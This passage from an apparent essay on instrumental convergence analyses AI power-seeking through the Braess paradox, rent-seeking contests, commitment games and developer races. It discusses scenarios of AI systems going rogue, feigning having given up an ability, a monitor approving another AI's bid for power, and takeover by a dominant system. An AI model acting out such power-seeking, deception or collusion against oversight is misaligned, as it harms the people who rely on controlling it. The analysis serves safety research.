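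Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, goes further in that direction and defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the other agent does, which is close to the idea that Turner considered and dropped. Oberman studies an AI adviser, and the main finding about power is that a person can guarantee less as more of their behavior follows the advice. The definition needs no distribution over possible goals. Oberman, citing philosophers' criticisms, regards that distribution as the weak point of the theorems about power-seeking.

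Measuring an agent's power by what it can guarantee removes the need to choose an equilibrium. In the example with 18 drivers, a driver without the bridge who tosses a coin between the two old routes has an expected cost of 305, however the other 17 divide between them. With the bridge open to everyone, the others can all use both congestible links, and the lowest cost a driver can guarantee is 360. These figures are also new calculations.

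A new option for one agent never reduces what that agent can guarantee, and a new option for the others never increases it. When everyone gets the option, each agent's guarantee can rise or fall. On this network it falls by 55 for each driver, but a driver without access to the bridge could guarantee only 390 while the other 17 could use it.

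## The view that such losses weaken instrumental convergence

Most of the case for instrumental convergence concerns an agent whose surroundings do not react to it. An agent that shares the world with others has rivals, lenders and partners, who may respond to what it can do as well as to what it does. Critics can use this in several ways to argue that the thesis is weaker than it looks. Their strongest arguments mostly do not depend on the Braess paradox, although it seems to support their view.

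### When everyone attains the same means

Bostrom defines a convergent means as one whose attainment raises an agent's chance of success for many goals and in "a wide range of situations". One possible situation is that everybody attains it together. Suppose travel on the 18-driver network is measured in minutes, and the surgeon has 320 minutes to reach the hospital. Before the bridge opens, the trip takes 300 minutes and she arrives in time. Once all 18 drivers have the bridge, it takes 360 and she is late. The same happens on any errand with a deadline between 300 and 360 minutes. If money or better technology worked this way whenever many AI systems acquired it, it would fail Bostrom's definition in the situations where there are many such systems.

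Whether the bridge raises or lowers the surgeon's chances depends on what one compares it with. The bridge makes the surgeon late compared with a town that has no bridge, but it does no harm compared with a town where only the surgeon lacks access to it, because the trip would then take 390 minutes instead of 360. If the deadline were 370 minutes, access to the bridge would get the surgeon there in time. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the related point that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

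The surgeon chooses the route of only one car, so the relevant comparison holds other drivers' routes fixed. In that comparison, access to the bridge can never turn a punctual trip into a late one. Bostrom's inference requires the means to be useful to each agent individually. He never claimed that agents would be better off when the means becomes common, and his inference doesn't depend on it.

The objection is still partly right. The bridge saves 110 for the first driver to use it and only 30 for the last, so crowding makes it less valuable. If crossing carried a charge of 50, between 12 and 14 of the drivers would cross and the rest would stay on the old routes. (These figures, and any others in this section without a cited source, are new calculations.) Competition can therefore reduce the number of agents that pursue a means when using it carries a charge. But this is ordinary congestion,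 which also occurs without the paradox. With ten drivers on the network, the bridge's value to each falls from 150 to 110 as the others start using it, yet all ten end up better off than before it opened.

### Power as a set of lotteries

The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume that the agent's environment is fixed, so one might suspect that their conclusion holds only when no other agents are making choices. Tarsney (2025) uses a more general model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and reaches a more qualified conclusion.

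An agent in this model moves through a decision tree, where some forks are its own choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. Each plan it could follow gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, without favoring any outcome, and proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there. An all-purpose resource such as money or energy might extend the set in this way. Survival roughly fits the simple case, because a surviving agent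 could get much the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

Tarsney concedes that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He therefore also considers looser rankings, which let one relabel the outcomes before comparing the two sets. One of these rankings still predicts which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose, but he proves that no ranking can do this for every pair.

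The proof uses an example with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should prefer the first position, where it can avoid the disaster for certain, because its best chance of avoiding it in the second is 5/6. An agent that cares only about getting one outcome should prefer the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which position a random agent will probably choose therefore depends on how common these two kinds of goal are.

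Tarsney thinks these gaps in what the thesis predicts matter more in some worlds than in others. In his model, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is at least as good as any other position for every agent. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it will be tempted to try unless it already expects to do very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a "complex multipolar world", however, even the strongest agents cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power usually carries great risks and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney writes that convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world.

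This does limit the thesis, but the limit comes from trade-offs that each agent faces separately, not from collective losses. The tree represents other agents only as chance events. It can still include their reactions if they are predictable, because the chances can depend on which choice the agent makes.

If only one of the 18 drivers receives a permit for the bridge, that driver can still take an old route for 300, so the permit adds a possibility and removes none. Opening the bridge to everyone removes the 300 trip from every driver's set and leaves trips of 360 and 390. Neither the old set nor the new one contains the other, so the simple ranking does not order them. But no driver ever has to choose between the two sets, because each chooses a route after the authorities have decided about the bridge.

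An agent can also have great power in a world with many other agents. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any suggestion about the toppings, so each of them has absolute power over the order. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and refuse to give way, but he leaves open when that gives them reason to disempower one another. Rivals can also give an agent reasons to seek power that it would lack if it were alone. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent with no rivals would lack the reasons to develop technology that come from unwanted arms races.

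### A borrower who could run away

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin denied that having more choices is always better. Course notes from Pomona College summarize the reasoning he rejected: nobody has to take the additional option, so having it can't leave anyone worse off. This is the same rule about added routes, and it holds as long as other people act the same way whether or not you have the option, but sometimes they act differently.

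The economist Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations, the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. The second is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts, since nobody could rely on its promises.

Suppose a borrower needs 100 for a project that will bring in 150, and a lender wants 120 back. A borrower who repays keeps 30, but one who can abscond will keep all 150.

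| | Lender makes the loan | Lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower can abscond | 150 | 0 |
| Borrower cannot abscond | 30 | 0 |

Within each column, the ability to abscond does the borrower no harm, and in the first column it is worth 120. But the lender sees the borrower's row before choosing the column. If the borrower can abscond, the lender refuses the loan and the borrower gets nothing; otherwise, the lender makes the loan and the borrower gets 30. The borrower would therefore pay up to 30 to lose the ability. In this case the incentive reverses, and an agent that understood its situation would give up an option it could have kept for free.

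On the road, the other drivers also change their behavior, which leaves everyone 60 worse off. But they change it because they can now use the bridge themselves. If one driver gave up access, even publicly, the other 17 would still cross, and that driver's total would be 390 instead of 360. The lender, by contrast, reacts to what this particular borrower can do.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether other people's response to your having the option hurts you more than the option helps you. The borrower who could abscond loses a loan worth 30, and being able to abscond is worth nothing once the lender has refused. The driver with access to the bridge saves between 30 and 110, and that access doesn't change anyone else's route for the worse.

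The test can give either result for the borrower. Suppose the same freedom to leave town would also let the borrower take a better job elsewhere. If that job were worth 10 more than staying, the borrower should still give up the freedom and take the loan, but if it were worth 40 more, the borrower should keep the freedom and go without the loan.

Others must also be able to see that the option is gone. In Schelling's example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up some freedom for nothing. If the seller has also made a binding commitment to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

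These conditions are common enough to matter. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and that an agent with more options than others may provoke resentment and competition. Bostrom himself noted that the usual proof that information never hurts assumes that agents are not transparent to one another. If operators could see that an AI system was able to copy itself elsewhere, they might give it less access to anything else, and the ability could then fail the test.

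A defender of instrumental convergence can answer that the borrower gives up one option to gain something more useful, money. Given how the lender will react, a borrower who can't abscond has more options than one who can, because only the borrower who can't abscond will get the loan and be able to carry out the project. Running off with the money was never really an option, because the lender would not have lent it. Power in the broad sense is therefore still worth seeking, even though not every particular option or ability is worth having. This weakens the thesis less than it might appear to, but it makes an agent's behavior harder to predict. To know whether an agent would keep an ability, one would have to know who was watching and what they would do about it.

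The borrower would do even better by secretly keeping the ability to abscond while appearing to have given it up. The borrower therefore has an incentive to give up the option only to the extent that the lender can detect the pretense.

### Changing one's goals to win trust

Keeping one's present goals is one of the five means on Bostrom's list. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if its future self wants something else. But Bostrom also described cases in which an agent would benefit from deliberately changing its goals. If potential partners can see what it wants, they may refuse to deal with it because they can't trust it to keep its side of a bargain. The agent could then make honoring its commitments a final goal and let them verify the change.

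The borrower could also get the loan by changing its own goals. Suppose it is an AI system that can rewrite its goals, and the lender can inspect them. The system gives itself an aversion to default strong enough to outweigh a gain of 120. It will now repay, so the lender makes the loan. The system ends up with 30 instead of nothing, which is better by the standard of its original goals.

An agent can serve a goal better by diluting it because the lender responds to the agent's goal as well as to the repayment. The agent could have repaid the loan under the old goal too, but it would have had every reason to abscond once it had the money, and the lender would have known this in advance.

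Competition for trust could lead systems to change their goals further. Suppose two systems want the same loan, worth 30 to whichever gets it, and the lender picks the one whose goals look more reliable, tossing a coin if they look the same. Each can make its goals look more reliable by changing them further, which leaves it 5 worse off by its original goals. If neither does, each expects 15. If only one does, it gets 25 and the other gets nothing. If both do, each expects 10. Changing is better whatever the other system does, so both change and end up worse off than if neither had been able to. This contest has the same structure as the 18-driver network, with the ability to change goals in place of the bridge.

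Even here, agents with very different goals all have reason to become trustworthy, or whatever the lender takes for trustworthy, and to give up some of their original goals to do so. In some settings, the argument therefore replaces goal preservation with another convergent instrumental goal.

Those settings are fairly special. The inspection must be hard to fool, the partner must believe that the agent won't change its goals back, and the agent must need partners. Bostrom warned that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goals might turn on people as soon as it no longer does. An agent whose goals had really changed would lack that particular reason to turn on them, so others might insist on a change of goals rather than accept a promise.

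Goal preservation is also disputed for reasons unrelated to rivals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires will more often keep them than change them, at least in simple decisions, and considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

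### Useful means that an agent may not pursue

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's definition into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means are useful, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents will pursue them. He argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

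Gallow makes the same distinction with a different example. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what the attempt would require, how likely it is to succeed and what else the agent could be doing.

On the road there is no gap between the two claims, because the bridge is free, it takes no effort to reach, and each driver wants only a quick trip. A gap opens if the drivers also care about other things. Suppose all 18 are using the bridge, and one of them cares a little about the rest. Leaving would add 30 minutes to that driver's trip and save the other 17 a total of 170 minutes. The driver should leave if they value a minute of someone else's time at more than about 18% of a minute of their own.

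The collective loss does weaken the incentive for an agent that cares about others. The more harm an option does to them for each unit of benefit it brings its user, the less the agent has to care about them to refuse it. But the effect on the group can be small. If all 18 drivers weighed one another's time at 20% of their own, 16 would still cross the bridge. Travel times would be 340 for those 16 and 380 for the other two, so everyone would still be worse off than before the bridge opened. An agent that doesn't care about the others has no such reason to refuse the option, however large the loss.

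Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk requires more than Goal Pursuit. It also requires that agents pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people seek some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few try to rule the world. He argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't show that agents who seek some power would seek it to a catastrophic degree.

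One of Thorstad's objections concerns how those theorems count possibilities. Most assignments of rewards favor staying on because an agent that has shut down has only one state ahead of it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most assignments favor going there. Either adding Dreamland would be an easy way to make such agents safe, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior.

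Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling an agent's rewards shows what it might easily have wanted. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make his preference a matter of luck. The same might be true of the preferences of an AI system with a reasonable capacity to learn values.

Tarsney's approach suggests a partial reply. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, a built-in aversion to power is no more likely than a built-in attraction to it, and the two may roughly cancel out. Thorstad's objection is strongest when we do know something, such as how developers trained the system. The dispute is then about what goals AI systems will have, which instrumental convergence was never meant to settle.

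### A bias towards having more choices later

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. Given any two options in a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance.

A further bias appears when the agent makes several decisions in a row. Suppose it is offered ten different prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will want the first, so it will probably wait. More generally, Gallow's draft of the paper shows that, other things being equal, random desires favor choices that lead to more choices later.

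This resembles the reasoning about one room versus a corridor with ten rooms, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or power. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so the agent is more likely to play. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, better reasoning, technology or resources. He also doubts that an agent would get more choices by eliminating people, because other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions on it.

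One reader of the draft described a world where an agent could improve its technology early and so have larger effects later, and expected most agents with random goals to do so. Gallow answered that two biases would have opposite effects here. If an early step leads to more choices, more plans begin with it, which favors that step, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader objected that Gallow had compared the wrong things. An agent with random goals may be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, each a million steps long, but nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what people mean by instrumental convergence. The reader also proposed a version with the same number of actions either way and no chance involved, so that neither bias would apply. That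 seems a fair challenge to the broader conclusion, though it doesn't affect the roulette example.

These results mostly leave out other agents, but the Braess paradox does bear on the phrase "other things being equal". The number of options an agent gains is a poor guide to its preferences when the same event gives everyone else new options too. Opening the bridge gives each driver more later choices, yet a driver who foresaw the traffic would vote against it.

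### What each argument removes

The arguments take different things away from instrumental convergence, and only some of them depend on the kind of loss that the drivers suffer.

| Argument | What the thesis loses | Connection with the Braess paradox |
|---|---|---|
| All agents may attain the means together | Any suggestion that agents benefit when a means becomes common | Direct, but each agent's incentive remains |
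| Rankings of power have gaps | Many predictions about agents that face trade-offs and have no path to near-absolute power | None |
| Others react to an option they can see | The idea that every added option is worth having | None, since the harm comes from one agent's own option |
| Agents may change their goals to win trust | Goal preservation, where partners can inspect goals | Only if agents compete to seem trustworthy |
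| A useful means may not be worth pursuing | The automatic step from usefulness to pursuit | Large losses to others deter agents that care about them |
| Random desires favor later choices, not power as such | Most of Bostrom's list, if Gallow is right | Slight, as a warning against counting options |

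## The view that such losses make many power-seeking AI systems more dangerous

If a loss to everyone leaves each agent's incentive in place, the loss doesn't make power-seeking less of a concern. The usual worry about instrumental convergence is that an AI system will succeed in taking power from people. The Braess paradox suggests that several AI systems may also compete for power even though the competition leaves all of them worse off. This could do far more damage than the bridge does in the example, where the 18 drivers arrive late at the beach.

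### When the option is power itself

The time that a driver saves is only a small part of power. A closer analogy would be an option to compete for power directly. Economists have a standard model of this kind, the rent-seeking contest associated with Gordon Tullock. Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture wealth that already exists, rather than to create more. (The application to AI agents is new, as is any figure below without a named source.)

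Suppose n agents compete for a prize worth V, such as control over a stock of computing hardware. Each agent decides how much of its own resources to spend on the competition, perhaps on hacking, lobbying or weapons. Its share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If agent i spends x and the others together spend S, then agent i ends up with:

V × x/(x + S) − x

The equilibrium takes three steps to find:

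1. Hold S fixed. An extra unit of spending brings the agent V × S/(x + S)² more of the prize and costs it 1. The agent should therefore keep spending until V × S/(x + S)² = 1.
2. The agents are all alike, so look for an equilibrium in which each spends the same amount, x. The others then spend S = (n − 1)x, and the total is nx. The condition in step 1 becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1.
3. Solve for x. Each agent spends (n − 1)V/n².

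Each agent gets V/n of the prize and keeps V/n² after subtracting what it spent. If the agents had spent nothing and divided the prize evenly, each would have kept V/n.

| Agents competing for a prize of 100 | Each keeps if nobody spends | Each spends in equilibrium | Each keeps in equilibrium | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 75 |
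| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 |

Two agents lose half of what they could have had, and ten agents lose nine-tenths. But an agent that stops spending while the others continue gets nothing. Holding back together is also unstable, because if two agents both spend nothing, either one could spend a single unit, take the whole prize and keep 99.

If the two agents could choose only between spending nothing and spending 25, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that spends 25 ends up with 75 instead of 50 if its rival spends nothing, and with 25 instead of nothing if its rival also spends 25. But when the agents can spend any amount, no single amount is best against everything the rival might spend. The best reply to a rival that spends 4 is to spend 16, and the best reply to a rival that spends 100 is to spend nothing.

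In a constant-sum game, a new option can't lower every player's POWER at once. Here it can, even though the size of the prize is fixed, because the agents use up some of their resources fighting over the prize.

These results assume that the agents are equally effective and value the prize equally, and that each cares only about what it keeps. They also assume that the agents choose once, at the same time, without a binding agreement, and that spending produces nothing except a larger share. The last assumption matters a great deal, because competition to build better technology can leave everyone richer, as it does in many markets.

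AI systems would not waste less of the prize just because hacking or lobbying took a fraction of the resources it takes today. If each unit of effort took half the resources, the agents would put in twice the effort and keep exactly what they kept before.

### Which multi-agent failures have this structure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

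Miscoordination has a different structure from the contest. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two. Neither model had anything to gain by blocking the road, and a shared rule would have solved the problem.

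The contest is a case of conflict, a word Hammond and colleagues use broadly for any result that falls short of the "Pareto frontier" when agents' goals partly overlap. A result falls short if some other result would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Two agents that keep 25 each fall short because they could have kept 50 each. The drivers on the bridge would also count as in conflict by this definition, although none of them wishes the others harm.

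The definition also covers failures caused by missing information. Two negotiators may each demand too much because neither knows how little the other would accept, and both might settle if they knew. In a social dilemma, by contrast, every agent can know all the facts and still do better by taking the harmful action.

Hammond and colleagues give a modest example of a social dilemma that AI could create. An AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later where to eat. The user benefits whatever other diners do. But if every assistant does this, the restaurants fill up with bookings that most people will cancel, and nobody can find a table. This is close to a Braess paradox, since the trouble starts when everyone gets a convenient new option.

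They also describe an experiment in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. Arms races developed even from a neutral start, and all five models studied escalated in some form when peaceful choices were available. This is weaker evidence for the paradox than it may seem. To demonstrate the same structure, the experiment would have to show that each escalation benefited the country that made it. The models may have just reproduced patterns from human writing about war.

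Conflict is worrying because greater ability may not cure it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating miscoordination as a "proper failure" that technical standards can reduce, and conflict and collusion as consequences of agents pursuing what they value. It also claims that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably drift toward such behavior regardless of safety training. That claim holds only if training leaves their goals unchanged. A driver who cares enough about the other 17 will leave the bridge, and training might produce agents that care about others in this way.

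Training and selection could also have the opposite effect. Hammond and colleagues suggest that if developers choose systems by how well they perform relative to others, they may favor aggressive or spiteful ones. In the contest, when two agents spend 25 each and one raises its spending to 30, it loses about half a unit and its rival loses about four and a half. An agent that cares only about what it keeps wouldn't do this, but one that developers select for beating its rivals would. If both agents care only about their lead over the other, they each spend 50, which together uses up the whole prize.

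None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its own user isn't enough, because loyal agents acting for different people can still produce a disaster together. For example, a surgeon's perfectly obedient AI driver would cross the bridge. This point is the view's most important addition to the usual case about power-seeking, in which the trouble starts with an AI system that has goals its makers did not intend.

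Groups of AI systems might also seek power in a way that none of their members does. Hammond and colleagues mention that power could be useful to a collective even when seeking it doesn't help any individual agent, which would reverse the drivers' situation. They call their discussion of such collective goals speculative and know of no example among advanced AI agents that poses an obvious risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, a summary published with the taxonomy in February 2025, that most of the dynamics it covers had not yet emerged.

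### When safety depends on many systems holding back

Like Gallow and Thorstad, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stresses that power could be useful to an AI system without being worth the attempt.

Much of the classic literature avoids this complication by assuming a single system with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. If success is nearly certain, the risk of failure gives the system little reason to hold back. If it has many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that it doesn't object to. Carlsmith finds this scenario disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities rise very fast, but far from certain, because the first superintelligent system would arrive when many slightly weaker ones already existed. People could use those to monitor and contain it.

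Carlsmith calls it a "global vulnerability condition" when people stay in control only because AI systems don't choose to seek power, because people succeed in restricting what the systems can do, or through some mixture of the two. His hope of avoiding a single dominant system depends on the work of other powerful AI systems. People who rely on those systems are vulnerable to them as well, so he thinks this wider kind of vulnerability will be much harder to avoid.

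A group of AI systems could fail people in two ways. In coordinated power-seeking, the systems work together. For example, a system that is supposed to monitor another might approve behavior that it can see is a bid for power. In uncoordinated power-seeking, each system acts alone. For example, one company's model might go rogue, seeking power in ways its makers didn't intend, and another company's model, asked to help stop it, might go rogue too, for its own reasons.

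Carlsmith points out that both stories need more explaining than a story about one system. All the relevant systems must have goals that lead them to seek power. If they coordinate, we must explain why they would prefer a deal with each other to one with humans, especially as each partner reduces the others' share. If they don't coordinate, we must explain why they all go rogue at about the same time, since long gaps would let people handle one before the next began.

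The contest offers a possible answer to the question of timing. While nobody is competing, an agent that holds back keeps its share. Once a rival starts to spend, an agent that still holds back gets nothing. One system's attempt to gain power could therefore give the others a reason to begin theirs, without any communication among them. (Carlsmith doesn't make this argument.)

But in the same model, systems might also have a reason to stay out. Suppose an agent can keep a secure 5 by continuing to work for people, and the prize is again 100. Four agents would compete and keep 6.25 each. A fifth would bring that down to 4, so it does better to keep its 5. Similarly, Carlsmith observes that a badly damaged world is less attractive for an AI to take over. Heavy losses from competing therefore deter agents that have a good alternative, but not agents whose rivals can take whatever they have.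 This view thus depends in large part on whether a system that stays out can still be safe from its rivals.

Multiple AI systems won't necessarily be rivals, either. Copies of one model are likely to have similar goals, so they are more likely to all go wrong together but have less reason to fight one another. However, Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power for itself, as clones of a thoroughly selfish person would.

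### The race between developers

The people and governments building AI systems may face a similar trap. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries trying to develop AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to managing risks.

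The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best to match the other's pace, so both going slowly and both going fast are stable outcomes.

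Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone brings a gain of 20 before any loss from disaster. If the expected loss is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 70, compared with 60 if both hold back. Both therefore accelerate and expect 50. If the expected loss is 30, accelerating alone brings only 50, so neither has reason to start. So the dilemma arises only if the disaster looks small enough relative to the prize.

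Abraham and colleagues assume that the loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once one has accelerated, the other can't avoid any of the loss by holding back. They acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger. In the example with a loss of 10, the second country would do better to hold back if accelerating added a further 25 to the loss. They also mention that countries may differ in their payoffs, and that one may be able to push more of the risk onto others.

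The AI company Anthropic changed its policy for this kind of reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

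A driver who leaves the crowded bridge at least saves the others time, whereas Anthropic claims that a lone pause would not help anyone else. That would be true in RAND's model, where the rival's acceleration has already created the full risk. But if each additional fast developer adds to the danger, a lone pause helps everyone else, and a company that declines to pause is more like a driver who stays on the bridge. Every developer with a competitor can also make Anthropic's argument, so if all of them accept it, none will be the first to stop.

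### Who bears the loss

Only the competing agents lose in the contest, so people might reasonably ask why they should mind if power-seeking AI systems waste one another's resources.

One reason is that competition between the agents may harm bystanders. Suppose each unit the agents spend does half a unit of harm to people, for instance by damaging power grids. One unopposed agent does no harm this way, two do 25 units in total, and ten do 45. If the prize was also taken from people, they lose the full 100 however many agents compete, and any fighting adds to their loss.

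AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a wiki page about threats to humanity's survival, gives an example involving companies. Competition may already force farmers' suppliers to use cheap pesticides with bad side effects. If AI could find more effective pesticides whose harms are harder to trace, competition might force every company to sell them. The companies might profit no more than before, while the damage would fall mainly on people who had no part in the decision.

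People could also gain from the AI systems' losses. Suppose people hold resources worth 40 that the contest doesn't affect. Ten AI agents would have 100 between them if they shared the prize peacefully, but only 10 if they competed for it. In the second case, people would be in a strong position to set terms, or at least to make a deal with some of the agents against the rest. If there were only two agents, they would have 50 left after the contest, still more than the people.

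This advantage depends on what the agents spent their resources on. Money spent on lawsuits against one another is gone, but an arms race leaves weapons behind. Two AI systems might both build up their capabilities and end up no stronger relative to each other, but much more dangerous to people who built up nothing.

People sometimes want AI systems to be stuck in a dilemma, because the losses that the systems impose on each other can benefit everyone else. Sellers who undercut one another all earn less than they would if they kept prices high, but their customers pay less. Hammond and colleagues report that German gas stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, and that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations. This suggests that the algorithms had learned to avoid competing. Some methods for making AI safe similarly rely on one system to expose another's misbehavior,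 and fail if the two cooperate.

The view is therefore strongest when the agents compete for things that people need, or with weapons that would also hurt people. Even then, the size of the harm is uncertain. AI Impacts lists the objections that no known case of such competition has threatened humanity's survival, and that advanced AI might reduce destructive competition as well as increase it. These objections don't rule out a catastrophe, but they show that a loss for all the competitors does not by itself imply one.

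### A race needs rivals

The losses in the contest are greatest when the agents are evenly matched. Suppose one of two agents gets nine times as much effect from each unit it spends. In equilibrium each spends 9. The stronger agent takes 90% of the prize and is left with 81 after its spending, while the weaker one is left with 1. Total spending is 18, down from 50 when the agents are evenly matched. The stronger agent does better than the 50 it would get from an even split, as it does whenever it is more than about 2.4 times as effective as its rival. The contest is then good for one agent and bad for the other, so it no longer resembles the drivers' situation.

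AI Impacts notes that racing is worthwhile only if competitors have some doubt about who will win, so better information about who is ahead could make them race less. An AI system with no serious rival would have no reason to race.

That would be little comfort to people, because a system with no rivals is the danger described in the classic argument. It would spend nothing on a fight and keep the whole prize of 100. The prospect of one dominant system also doesn't prevent a race beforehand. If several systems, or their developers, each have a fair chance of becoming dominant, they are competing for a prize larger than any single stock of resources. In the contest, doubling the prize doubles what each competitor spends.

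## The view that capable agents would agree to hold back

The drivers on the crowded bridge can all work out that they would each save 60 if they all went back to the old routes, nine on each, yet nobody moves. We might expect more capable agents to do better, because if they could foresee a shared loss, they would presumably find a way to avoid it.

Foresight alone doesn't help, because the bridge is still each driver's dominant option. Capable agents would hold back only if one agent's restraint brought about restraint by the others, or at least went along with it. There are several ways this might happen, and the 18-driver network shows what each would take. (The calculations for that network below are new.)

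### A pact to stay off the bridge

If k drivers agree to stay off the bridge and split evenly between the old routes while the rest cross, each congestible link carries 18 − k/2 cars. Travel time is then 390 − 5k for a driver who stays off the bridge and 360 − 10k for one who crosses.

| Members of the pact | Each member pays | Each bridge user pays | A member who breaks the pact saves |
|---|---|---|---|
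| 2 | 380 | 340 | 30 |
| 6 | 360 | 300 | 50 |
| 8 | 350 | 280 | 60 |
| 12 | 330 | 240 | 80 |
| 18 | 300 | – | 110 |

If two drivers agree to hold back, each loses 20 compared with the 360 that every driver incurs when all cross. A pact of six breaks even. The smallest pact in which every member gains has eight drivers. Each of them gains only 10, while each of the ten drivers outside gains 80. So every driver would like a pact to exist but would rather stay out of it, and the temptation to leave grows with the size of the pact.

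An enforceable contract with the right terms can solve this. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each party's promise depends on the other's. Suppose the drivers' contract takes effect only if all 18 sign. If anyone refuses, the contract lapses and each driver's cost stays at 360, so the others lose nothing by signing. If the other 17 have signed, the last driver's signature cuts that driver's cost from 360 to 300. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing.

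Any one driver can make this contract fail, perhaps just by not having heard of it. A contract that needs only eight signatures is easier to complete. With exactly eight signatories, none gains by withdrawing, since that would end the pact and return their cost to 360. But the other ten drivers have no reason to join, and the group's total cost is 5,600 instead of 5,400.

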